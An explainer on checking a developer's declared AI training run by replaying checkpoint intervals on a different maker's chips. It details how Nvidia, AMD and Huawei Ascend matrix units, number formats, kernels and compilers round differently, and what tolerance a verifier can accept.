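# Checking an AI training run by re-running it on another maker's chips

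## What replay checks, and why the verifier may have different chips

Replay is a way to check a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer saves copies of the model during training. A verifier loads one copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the developer's next copy. Researchers have proposed replay for international agreements on AI, under which one state would want evidence that another has described its training runs accurately.

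One state might declare a training run on Ascend chips, the AI accelerators made by the Chinese company Huawei, while the state that wants to check the declaration has only Nvidia GPUs. (An accelerator is a chip for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs.) The party that declares the run is usually called the *prover*, and the party that checks it is called the *verifier*. The verifier repeats a stretch of the training and compares its numbers with the declared ones. Even if the prover told the truth and the verifier makes no mistakes, the numbers will differ, because the two kinds of chip round differently and the small differences carry over from each training step to the next. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest prover will try to hide its cheating within that limit.

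Runs of this sort already exist. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the Xingchen AGI Lab of China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, describes pretraining a 285-billion-parameter language model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. No treaty requires anyone to let a foreign inspector repeat part of that run, but it is a fair example of what an inspector would have to check.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them over many thousands of nearly identical steps. A step begins with the forward pass, which feeds a batch of text through the model and produces predictions. A loss function turns the predictions into a single number, larger when they are worse. The backward pass then works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Finally the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.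 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the whole thing in two lines:

$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))$$

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the batch at step $i$, $f$ is the model with weights $W_i$, $L$ is the loss, $g_i$ is the gradient and $u$ is the update rule.

The update rule depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. China Telecom's lab used a newer optimizer called Muon for the weights that form matrices, and Muon also keeps a running average. A verifier who received only the weights would have to start these averages from zero, and the replay would differ from the original run at the first step, even on identical chips.

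What the verifier needs is the full training state:

- the weights
- the optimizer's stored values
- the step count, since the size of the updates usually follows a schedule
- the state of the random-number generator
- the position in the training data

A checkpoint is a training state saved at a given step. For the 285-billion-parameter model, the weights alone take up about 1.1 terabytes at four bytes each.

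### What a replay tests

An interval is the stretch of steps between two checkpoints. To check one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared batches, and compares the result with the prover's declared end checkpoint. The verifier can replay a sample of intervals instead of the whole run if it can pick them after the prover has committed to its checkpoints.

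Suppose the prover declares that an interval used only web text, when it also used a collection of virology papers. Gradients from those papers moved the weights, so a replay on the web text alone will not reach the declared checkpoint. An undeclared change to the loss function or the model's design shows up in the same way. Such changes show up more clearly the further they move the weights compared with ordinary rounding differences.

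Replay also helps the verifier check how much computing the prover did. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). China Telecom's model uses 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it needs roughly 10¹¹ operations per token. Once the verifier trusts the declared steps, it can add up the operations and check whether they account for the hours that the prover's chips were busy. Using different chips makes this harder, even apart from rounding, because the verifier cannot tell how long the Ascends needed by timing a replay on Nvidia GPUs. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the implementation. The verifier therefore needs a separate estimate of how efficiently the prover's chips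 ran.

A match shows that the declared data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the prover may still have got there another way. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data. An honest replay of that code would match perfectly. A prover could also join pieces of different runs and present them as one. There are few such joins, so a random sample of intervals will probably miss them, and the better defense is to check every interval with a test that takes little compute.

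Baker and colleagues collect more than a dozen constraints on declarations to guard against such forgeries. For example, the starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random, and a checkpoint should show signs of having memorized the most recent training data. They add that it is unclear which constraints would be enough and that the experimental tests so far are limited. Some constraints also require the verifier to reproduce the gradients or the intermediate values inside the model, and rounding differences between chips affect those comparisons too.

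### Where the idea comes from

Jia and colleagues introduced replay in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the prover logs snapshots of the weights and a record of which data it used, and a verifier replays segments to check whether the log is consistent.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to regulation. On Ansari's account, Shavit proposed that firmware on the chips save snapshots of the weights from time to time, compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each, and store the hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would take logs from a sample of chips and check them against the declared training. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but found them too inefficient at this scale. The alternative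 was to run the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

That cluster reappears in later work on treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, so a check between Ascend and Nvidia chips is close to its central case. One goal is to show that a known data center is not carrying out a large, forbidden training run. The data center would keep a register of what its chips did, and the verifier would re-run part of the declared work in a mutually trusted facility. The two sides would then check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted facility "a tall order".

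Baker and colleagues include replay in a scheme with six layers of verification, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblower programs. Replay checks only whether the declared training is accurate, and sensors such as power meters check only whether the declaration leaves anything out.

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by feasibility and places proof-of-learning and Shavit's extension of it in the class "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, and finds more broadly that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

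Baker and colleagues treat differences in hardware as a replicability problem. A verifier may fail to reproduce an honest program's results because they can depend on which hardware product ran it and on random hardware behavior. They write that the parties can either remove this variation, perhaps at significant cost, or model it statistically, which works as long as honest variation isn't large enough to hide the signs of cheating.

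The evidence they cite is encouraging but narrow. In 2023 training experiments by Choi and colleagues, random hardware behavior looked small next to the signs of non-compliance. That finding covers the slight differences that appear when the same chip repeats a computation. It doesn't establish how large the differences become when the chip changes, as when a verifier uses Nvidia chips to check a run declared on Ascend chips.

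### Why not use the same chips?

The verifier might well be able to get access to Ascend chips, but a rented cluster under Huawei's control is a poor place to check a Chinese declaration. Huawei's cloud division scheduled a service on its newer Ascend 950 chips for global markets from November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The 950 is also a different chip from the 910C.

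A verifier that buys the same kind of chips as the prover still has to trust their maker. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the verifier vouches for the integrity of the trusted cluster by supplying, securing and operating its chips. But they warn that a verifier may distrust the chips' designers and manufacturers, especially when the United States and China are involved. An Ascend chip with a hidden function could in principle return the answer the prover wants. A verifier might therefore prefer Nvidia GPUs because they are not the prover's chips, and accept the rounding problems that result.

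The hardware used for AI training in China and elsewhere is diverging. The clearest evidence is that Chinese developers now train large models without Nvidia chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, reported in July that the delivery company Meituan had built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters without Nvidia hardware. China Telecom's lab has published a 29-billion-parameter version of its larger model, and trained this smaller version entirely on Ascend chips. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported that a growing number of Chinese labs were experimenting with domestic chips for earlier phases of training.

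Training on these chips is not yet routine. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had done well at running finished models but were struggling with training, which is far more complex. Still, the hardware base is growing. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported Huawei's statement in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes", large groups of chips that each work as one machine. Two more chips, the 960DT and the 960PR, are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). New US rules in November 2026, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), restrict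 remote access to advanced US chips, which gives Chinese developers another reason to use Chinese ones.

The drift extends beyond the choice of supplier to software and model design. China Telecom's lab wrote its training system for MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to the PyTorch framework that most developers use on Nvidia GPUs. It also designed the model to suit the 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at moving data to and from memory. The lab therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. Somebody has to translate the prover's program before a verifier can run it on its own machines, and both sides then have to agree that the translation is faithful.

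### Why the same sum comes out differently

Even if the translation is perfect, the numbers will still differ, because computers store most fractions only approximately. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the significant digits. Formats differ in how many bits they give to the exponent and the fraction.

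| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 256 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 8 |

The last column shows how coarse the short formats are. In BF16, the next number after 256 is 258. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between them, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256, so a count that goes up by 1 each time gets stuck there. Developers accept this coarseness because short numbers are fast and take little memory. They typically multiply in BF16, and increasingly in FP8, but keep long running sums in FP32.

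Because of rounding, the order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the result. Exact addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not. For example, in FP16, adding 65504 and −65504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If 1 is added to 65504 first, the exact answer is 65505, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds back to 65504. Subtracting 65504 then gives 0, even though both calculations followed the rounding rules.

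That example is deliberately extreme. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give a more ordinary one in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32 in two different orders, then round to FP16. The FP32 sums differ only in their last digits, but they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds to 23.375 and the other to 23.390625, the next FP16 number.

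Training involves many such sums. The 285-billion-parameter model has a width of 4,096, so one entry in the output of a matrix multiplication can be a sum of 4,096 products. An accelerator splits that work among many units and then combines their partial totals in an order called its reduction order. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPUs differ in the number and size of their compute units, so software divides the work differently on each to keep it fast. Differences in memory and cache can also change the order.

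They also show that this is enough to make whole training runs diverge. Training came out differently on each of three types of Nvidia GPU, even with the same software version, the same random seed and the libraries' deterministic settings. Nvidia and Huawei chips differ in more ways, since matrix units from different makers round differently even within one small block.

### What counts as a match

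The strictest standard is bit-exact agreement, in which every bit of the replayed checkpoint matches the declared one. It is also the easiest to apply, since the two sides only need to compare hashes, and the result is unambiguous. But changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. An honest Ascend run would therefore fail on Nvidia GPUs practically every time, unless the verifier could reproduce the Ascend's rounding in software or the prover had trained in a way that made its rounding reproducible.

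A verifier can instead accept any result within a tolerance, for example if the distance between the replayed weights and the declared weights is below some limit. If the limit is too tight, the verifier accuses honest provers (a false rejection), and if it is too loose, it passes dishonest ones (a false acceptance). Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers forged proof-of-learning records by exploiting the tolerance that hardware differences force a verifier to allow.

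The loosest standard requires only similar final behavior, meaning that versions of the model trained on each kind of chip reach about the same loss or test scores. That may be enough for an engineer moving a model from one chip to another, but it is weak evidence for a verifier. Srivastava and colleagues note that models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy yet make very different individual predictions, so a matching score does little to show that two sets of weights share a history. The verifier would also have to repeat most of the run, losing the main computational saving of replay. And a prover that slipped a few thousand forbidden documents into trillions of tokens of ordinary text would probably pass.

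## How the matrix units of different makers round

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication, and accelerators do it in special circuits, the matrix units. Nvidia calls its version a tensor core, AMD a matrix core and Huawei a cube unit. Each one multiplies small blocks of two matrices and adds the products to a running total. For a single entry of the output, the operation is

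$$d = c + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N$$

Here each $p$ is the product of two numbers, one from each matrix, $c$ is the total so far, and $N$ is how many products the unit adds at once. This operation is a block multiply-add. A sum of 4,096 products takes 512 block multiply-adds on a unit with $N = 8$, and software sets the order for combining the blocks.

The IEEE 754 standard fixes how ordinary floating-point addition rounds, but the fast matrix units for AI mostly don't follow it. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that rounding after every addition would require extra circuitry, which may not be worth adding for AI workloads that tolerate rounding errors. Nvidia doesn't document what its units do instead. Its programming manual, quoted in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025), leaves the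 accumulation order and the rounding "unspecified". Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who fed the chips carefully chosen numbers and looked at the results.

### Inside an Nvidia tensor core

Khattak and Mikaitis modeled the tensor cores of 11 Nvidia GPUs. On an A100, with FP16 or BF16 inputs and an FP32 result, a block multiply-add has five steps:

1. The unit multiplies eight pairs of numbers exactly. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits, so a product has at most 22 and needs no rounding.
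2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total, and shifts the other numbers to the right to match. This is like lining up decimal points before adding by hand.
3. It cuts each number to fit a window of 26 bits, with 2 before the binary point and 24 after it. Any bits beyond the right-hand edge disappear, which is called truncation.
4. It adds the nine numbers as integers. The adder has spare bits for carries, so this step is exact.
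5. It converts the sum to FP32, which has 23 bits after the binary point, and truncates again.

Only steps 3 and 5 lose information. The order of the eight products within a block makes no difference, because integer addition is associative, but the order of the blocks matters, because the unit truncates each block's result before starting the next.

The window and the block size changed from one generation to the next. These are Khattak and Mikaitis's figures for FP32 results:

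| GPU | Input format | Products per block | Window (bits before + after the point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 4 | 2 + 23 |
| A100 | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 2 + 24 |
| H100, B200 | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 2 + 25 |
| L40S | FP8 | 16 | 2 + 13 |
| H100 | FP8 | 32 | 2 + 13 |
| B200 | FP8 | 32 | 2 + 25 |

One extra bit in the alignment window can change the result of a sum. Suppose a matrix unit adds two products of 2⁻²⁴ each to a running total of 1. The exact answer is 1 + 2⁻²³, which is the next FP32 number after 1. The V100 keeps 23 bits after the binary point, and 2⁻²⁴ needs a 24th, so it drops both products and returns 1. The A100 has one extra alignment bit, so it keeps both products, adds them to make 2⁻²³, and returns 1 + 2⁻²³.

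The FP8 rows differ much more. The H100's FP8 circuit drops any product more than about 8,000 times smaller than the largest number in its block, while the B200 keeps bits 4,096 times finer than that. A verifier would also have to know which instruction the prover's software used, not just which chip it ran on. One of the H100's FP8 instructions uses the FP8 circuit, but another converts the inputs to FP16 and sends them through the FP16 circuit.

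### Recovering what the makers don't document

Researchers find out how a matrix unit rounds by giving it sums whose computed answer depends on the unit's design. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) describes an early test that gave the V100 the sum 2 + ¾ × 2⁻²². FP32 numbers just above 2 are 2⁻²² apart, so rounding to nearest would give 2 + 2⁻²². The V100 returned 2, and it returned −2 when the signs were reversed, so it rounded both sums toward zero.

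Valpey and colleagues used an automated theorem prover to generate sharper tests and concluded that the matrix units truncate. This looks like rounding toward zero, which is how earlier researchers described it, but is slightly different. By their account, a V100 should compute 1 − 2⁻²⁵ as 1, because it drops the small number before subtracting. True rounding toward zero would give 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the next FP32 number down.

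Researchers can find the block size by testing where two small numbers stop being added together. They set the running total to 1, put 2⁻²⁴ in the first position and try a second 2⁻²⁴ in each later position in turn. In the same block, the two small numbers add up to 2⁻²³, which is large enough to change the total, but in different blocks each is added to the 1 separately and lost. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, ran this test on AMD's MI300 chips. The result changed after the eighth position, so those chips add eight products at a time.

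Such tests can only find features that somebody thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore also built a software model of each unit and compared it with the real chip on millions of random inputs. The first comparison failed, which led them to a feature that earlier studies had missed. The result can depend on which two factors made a product, even when the product's value is the same. For example, when the V100 adds two products of 2⁻²³ to a product of 2.25, it returns 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. The V100 leaves 1.5 × 1.5 in the binary form 10.01 without shifting the point, which leaves room for one more low-order bit.

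A model of the A100 that lacked this feature gave the wrong answer for 15.5% of random FP16 inputs. The second comparison also failed, on extremely small numbers, a problem that a GitHub user had reported. In the third, the models matched every chip on every test.

Khattak and colleagues calculated for their AMD models that if ten million random trials produce no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is almost certainly below 1.4 in a million. A forward pass through China Telecom's model, which has 17 billion active parameters, takes about 2 billion blocks of eight per token, so a rate just under that bound would still allow nearly 3,000 wrong blocks per token. The true rate may well be zero, but random testing on this scale can't establish that. Real training data also has a different spread of values from the random inputs.

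### AMD's matrix cores

The AMD chips measured span three generations and differ from one another about as much as they differ from Nvidia's. The MI100 adds the running total and four FP16 products (two for BF16) exactly, then rounds once to the nearest FP32 number. The MI210 and MI250 add products in pairs, round each partial sum to nearest, and add the running total last. These two chips also treat FP16 inputs smaller than about 0.00006 as zero.

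The MI300 chips are closer to Nvidia's A100. They align eight products and truncate them to 24 bits after the binary point. But they add the running total in a separate step, where some of the rounding is down, toward minus infinity, before a final rounding to nearest. Reversing every sign can therefore change the size of the answer. For example, adding 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ to 1 gives 1, but reversing all the signs gives −(1 + 2⁻²³).

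The published models make it possible to work out what each unit returns for a given sum. In this table the 1 is the running total, the other numbers are products, and the inputs are FP16:

| Unit | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ | 1 + (1.5 × 2⁻²³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| A100 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| H100, B200 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| MI100, MI250, MI300X | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²² |

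The exact answer in the first two columns is 1 + 2⁻²³. In the last column it lies halfway between two FP32 numbers, and the makers' results differ because Nvidia's units truncate and AMD's round to nearest even. The AMD chips match one another here only because the 1 is the running total. If the 1 is instead the first product, followed by two products of 2⁻²⁴, the MI250 loses both small products and returns 1, while the MI100 and MI300X still return 1 + 2⁻²³.

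These differences are in the last of FP32's 24 significant bits, about one part in ten million. Most of them disappear if the software rounds the total to BF16, which has only 8 significant bits. By a rough count, a difference of one FP32 step changes the BF16 result about once in 65,000 cases. When it does, the result changes by a full BF16 step. This is still often enough to matter, because a multiplication with 4,096 outputs per token produces about 4 million totals for 1,000 tokens. If each total differed by one FP32 step, about 60 of the BF16 results would change.

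Khattak and colleagues conclude that software settings cannot make different devices agree on such small products. Written descriptions of the units can also easily be wrong. The paper on Microsoft's MMA-Sim, which simulates these units, gives 31 bits for one intermediate value in the MI300, but Khattak and colleagues measured 32, and the simulator's own code uses 32.

### Ascend's cube unit

In Huawei's chips, the cube unit multiplies matrices and the vector unit does most other work, such as elementwise arithmetic, conversions between formats and sums outside matrix multiplication. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) gives the cube unit's speed as one 16 × 16 multiplication per cycle and lists FP16, BF16 and FP32 among the formats that the Ascend 910B supports. According to *AscendFHE* (2026), the cube and vector units of the 910B3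 are on separate cores and exchange data through the chip's global memory. The cube core therefore has to write out a total in some storage format before the vector unit can use it. If that format is BF16, the total is rounded once more.

The older Ascend 910A has no native FP32 matrix multiplication, so software has to build it from FP16 parts. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The program splits each FP32 number into an FP16 number and a small remainder, scales the remainder up (by 2¹² in the paper's experiments), and stores it in FP16 too. The product of two such numbers has four terms. The program computes three of them on the cube unit and leaves out the smallest, which is the product of the two remainders.

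The method approximates FP32 but does not reproduce it bit for bit. It gives about 22 significant bits where FP32 has 24, and on the 910A it ran at 77% of the highest speed possible with three multiplications. If a prover declared only that a layer used "FP32 matrix multiplication", the verifier could not tell which of these calculations to repeat. The calculation can differ even between two Ascend chips, because the 910B3 has native FP32 matrix multiplication.

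How Ascend's cube unit rounds inside a block matters more. Detailed models of this rounding now exist for Nvidia and AMD. No published measurement of the rounding, block size or window width turned up for Ascend, though one may exist in Chinese-language or company documents. Xue and colleagues assume that the unit adds FP16 products in FP32 and rounds to nearest, but write that they have not verified this directly.

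If they are right, Ascend would have the same entry as AMD in the last column of the table, and a replay on Nvidia chips would differ systematically from the original. Truncation always pushes a positive total down, so its errors accumulate, while errors from rounding to nearest go both ways and partly cancel. Even so, knowing that Ascend rounds to nearest would be far from enough to reproduce its results exactly, because all three AMD generations finish by rounding to nearest and still give different answers.

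This gap looks fairly easy to close, at least for someone with an Ascend chip. The test methods are public, and on AMD's GPUs a million random trials took one to two minutes. The comparison model took about 13 minutes more. Working out why a mismatch occurred is the slow part, and it still needs an expert. The work might also have to start again with each chip generation if Huawei changes its design as often as AMD has.

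### When one chip lacks the other's number format

Checking a run is harder when the prover trains in a number format that the verifier's chip doesn't support. Formats with the same name can also differ. AMD's MI300 chips and Nvidia's GPUs both have an FP8 format called E4M3, but its largest value is 240 on AMD's chips and 448 on Nvidia's.

The formats differ most at four bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so these formats store numbers in blocks that share a scale factor:

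| Format | Origin | Values per block | Shared scale | Magnitudes before scaling | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | Open Compute Project, an industry group | 32 | A power of two | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | Nvidia | 16 | An FP8 number, plus one FP32 scale for the whole matrix | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4.5 |
| HiFloat4 | Huawei | 64 | An 8-bit number, plus 24 one-bit exponents for smaller groups | 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25 | 4.5 |

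Suppose a block contains the numbers 5 and 6. With a scale of 1, MXFP4 and NVFP4 can store the 6 but must round the 5 to 4 or 6. With a combined scale of 4, HiFloat4 stores both exactly, as 1.25 and 1.5. Rounding the 5 creates a 20% error, which is more than a million times larger than a difference in the last bit of FP32. A verifier who reran a HiFloat4 run in NVFP4 would be doing a different computation, and no tolerance designed for ordinary rounding would cover the difference. Huawei's 8-bit format, HiFloat8, has the same kind of problem.

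The two formats can still produce models of similar quality. Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, trained three models on 50 billion tokens each, with 77% to 96% of the computation in 4-bit formats. They report how much higher the loss was than in a BF16 run of the same model, using the best settings they found for each format:

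| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

The authors work for Huawei, which designed HiFloat4, but they don't make much of its small lead over NVFP4. Only the smallest model had repeated runs, and they write that the gaps of about 0.1 points on the larger two could be run-to-run variation. (Their text also gives 1.19% for HiFloat4 on the smallest model, where their table has 1.25%.)

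They put more weight on what each format needed to train at all. HiFloat4 worked without extra techniques, but did best with a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a block so that a few large ones don't dominate. NVFP4 diverged in every run without its matrix-wide scale. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, helped MXFP4 slightly and made HiFloat4 much worse. So a verifier can't repeat a declared HiFloat4 run in NVFP4 with the other settings unchanged, because the run might not converge.

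A replay needs more than similar losses, so the verifier would have to simulate HiFloat4 on its own chips. No Ascend chip supported HiFloat4 or MXFP4 natively at the time of the study, so Taghian and colleagues converted the numbers in software and did every multiplication in BF16. As a first step, the verifier could do the same on an Nvidia GPU. A HiFloat4 value multiplied by its scale has at most six significant bits, and BF16 has room for eight, so it can hold every such value exactly.

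The verifier would also need the prover's exact rule for choosing the scales and the random signs used in the Hadamard transform. If the prover used stochastic rounding, the verifier would need the random numbers used for that too. The prover can supply all of this through the declared code and the saved state of the random-number generator.

The addition inside a native HiFloat4 unit is harder to simulate. Huawei's design takes a whole block of 64 values in one operation and applies most of the scales as simple bit shifts. Taghian and colleagues call their simulation bit-exact and expect native chips to produce the same loss curves. They may be right about the curves, but individual bits could still differ. A native unit will have its own window and rounding, and those could matter a lot, as they do in FP8, where the H100 keeps 13 bits after the point and the B200 keeps 25. Until someone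 measures a chip that runs HiFloat4 natively, a verifier can reproduce the stored numbers exactly but not the sums. It would also have to multiply at BF16 speed, losing the speed that makes 4-bit training attractive.

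## How compilers, fused kernels and libraries change the result

Software controls every step above the small blocks that a matrix unit computes, including when results are rounded for storage. Nvidia's software does this differently from Huawei's, and both change from one release to the next.

### Two paths from PyTorch to the chip

One line of a PyTorch program can multiply a batch of activations (the values passing through the model) by a matrix of weights. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch passes this operation to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. CUDA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels (programs that carry out an operation on the chip) and selects a suitable one. That kernel runs on the tensor cores and stores the result, usually in BF16. Later in the training step, a library called NCCL adds up the gradients from all the GPUs.

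*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the parts of Huawei's platform, CANN. An add-on called torch_npu matches each PyTorch operation with a CANN kernel, which comes from Huawei's operator library or an ahead-of-time compiler. If neither covers an operation or matrix shape, the software falls back to running operations one by one. HCCL, Huawei's counterpart to NCCL, adds up the gradients. In a run like China Telecom's, MindSpore replaces PyTorch and torch_npu.

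The rounding can change at every stage:

| Stage | Nvidia | Ascend | What can change the rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the program into kernels | PyTorch and its optional compiler | torch_npu and CANN's graph compiler | Fusion of neighboring operations |
| Picking a matrix kernel | cuBLAS | CANN's operator library | Tile sizes and split sums |
| Multiplying small blocks | Tensor core | Cube unit | Block size, alignment and truncation |
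| Attention | FlashAttention or another kernel | A kernel written for Ascend | Block size and the running softmax |
| Exponentials and roots | Special function units | Vector unit | The approximation in the circuit or library |
| Adding up gradients within a chip | Atomic or ordered addition | Atomic or ordered addition | Timing of the threads |
| Adding up gradients across chips | NCCL | HCCL | Network layout and number of chips |

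Some mismatches come from bugs. Yu had to apply twelve patches to run two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend chips. One fault silently corrupted the output when Yu split the model into two stages on different chips. A verifier who finds a large mismatch therefore has to consider errors in translating the code for the other chips, as well as rounding and cheating.

### Tiles and split sums

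A matrix kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each one to a group of arithmetic units. For every number in a tile, the group adds 4,096 products in order to an FP32 total. A small output has too few tiles to keep the whole chip busy, so the kernel can also split each sum, for example into four sums of 1,024 products that run in parallel. Engineers call this split-K because K usually stands for the length of the sum.

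Splitting a sum changes the order of addition. In ordinary FP32 arithmetic, adding 16,777,216, 0, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because each 1 is too small to change the total. Adding the first two numbers and the last two separately gives 16,777,216 and 2, which add up to 16,777,218.

Cankaya (2026) reports in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that kernel selection follows fixed rules that depend on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version. But Cankaya found no obvious pattern in cuBLAS's selections and had to catalog them shape by shape.

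Batch size affects the shape, so adding texts to a batch can change the results for a text already in it. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other texts never made a difference. When the model read whole texts at once, the effect of batch size disappeared above about 4,000 tokens, because the software used the same kernels. Training also processes whole texts at once, so its forward pass may be just as stable. But Cankaya tested only finished models and didn't test the backward pass.

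On Ascend chips, two rows with identical data can give slightly different results in the same matrix multiplication. According to Huawei's *--deterministic_level* documentation, this happens because the order of accumulation may vary between rows. A compiler setting prevents this variation, but it slows the chip down, and Huawei restricts it to debugging for now.

### Fused operations

Much of a model consists of short operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, where moving data to and from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Kernel fusion saves time by doing several operations before writing anything back. It also removes the rounding at each intermediate write. Suppose one operation adds 1 to 256 and the next adds another 1, with results stored in BF16. If the operations run separately, each result rounds back to 256. A fused kernel that keeps the intermediate result in FP32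 returns 258.

Compilers also combine a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c and rounds once. Separate instructions round the product first and then the sum. With three significant decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0088.

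The PyTorch program doesn't show where a compiler has changed the arithmetic. Cankaya found that Nvidia's compiler fused a multiplication and an addition that came from different functions in the source code. In another kernel, it replaced a division with multiplication by a reciprocal, which also rounds differently. Huawei's compiler could make different changes to the same program and still be correct.

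### Attention and its exponentials

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens. The model computes a score $s_j$ for each of them, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average of vectors $v_j$:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j 2^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j 2^{s_j}}$$

Kernels scale the scores and use powers of 2, which are faster to compute than the powers of e used in textbooks. Large scores would overflow, so software first subtracts the largest score, $m$, from all of them. This doesn't change the exact answer.

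A simple program would compute every score, find the largest and then do the sums. FlashAttention, a widely used family of fused kernels, works through the scores in blocks and never stores them all. It doesn't know the largest score in advance, so it keeps a running maximum $m$, a running denominator $\ell$ and a running numerator $o$. For each new block $B$ it computes

$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in B} s_j\right)$$

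$$\ell' = 2^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in B} 2^{s_j-m'}$$

$$o' = 2^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_{j \in B} 2^{s_j-m'} v_j$$

The kernel divides $o$ by $\ell$ at the end. In exact arithmetic, block size would not affect the result. On a chip, rescaling by $2^{m-m'}$ can introduce rounding each time the maximum rises, and how often it rises depends on where the blocks begin and end. A kernel written for Ascend will probably use different blocks because the chip's memory has a different layout.

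Even on one GPU, the declared program may not determine which kernel runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) page says that its standard attention function can use any of four implementations, and that their results may not match bit for bit, so the prover has to declare which one it used.

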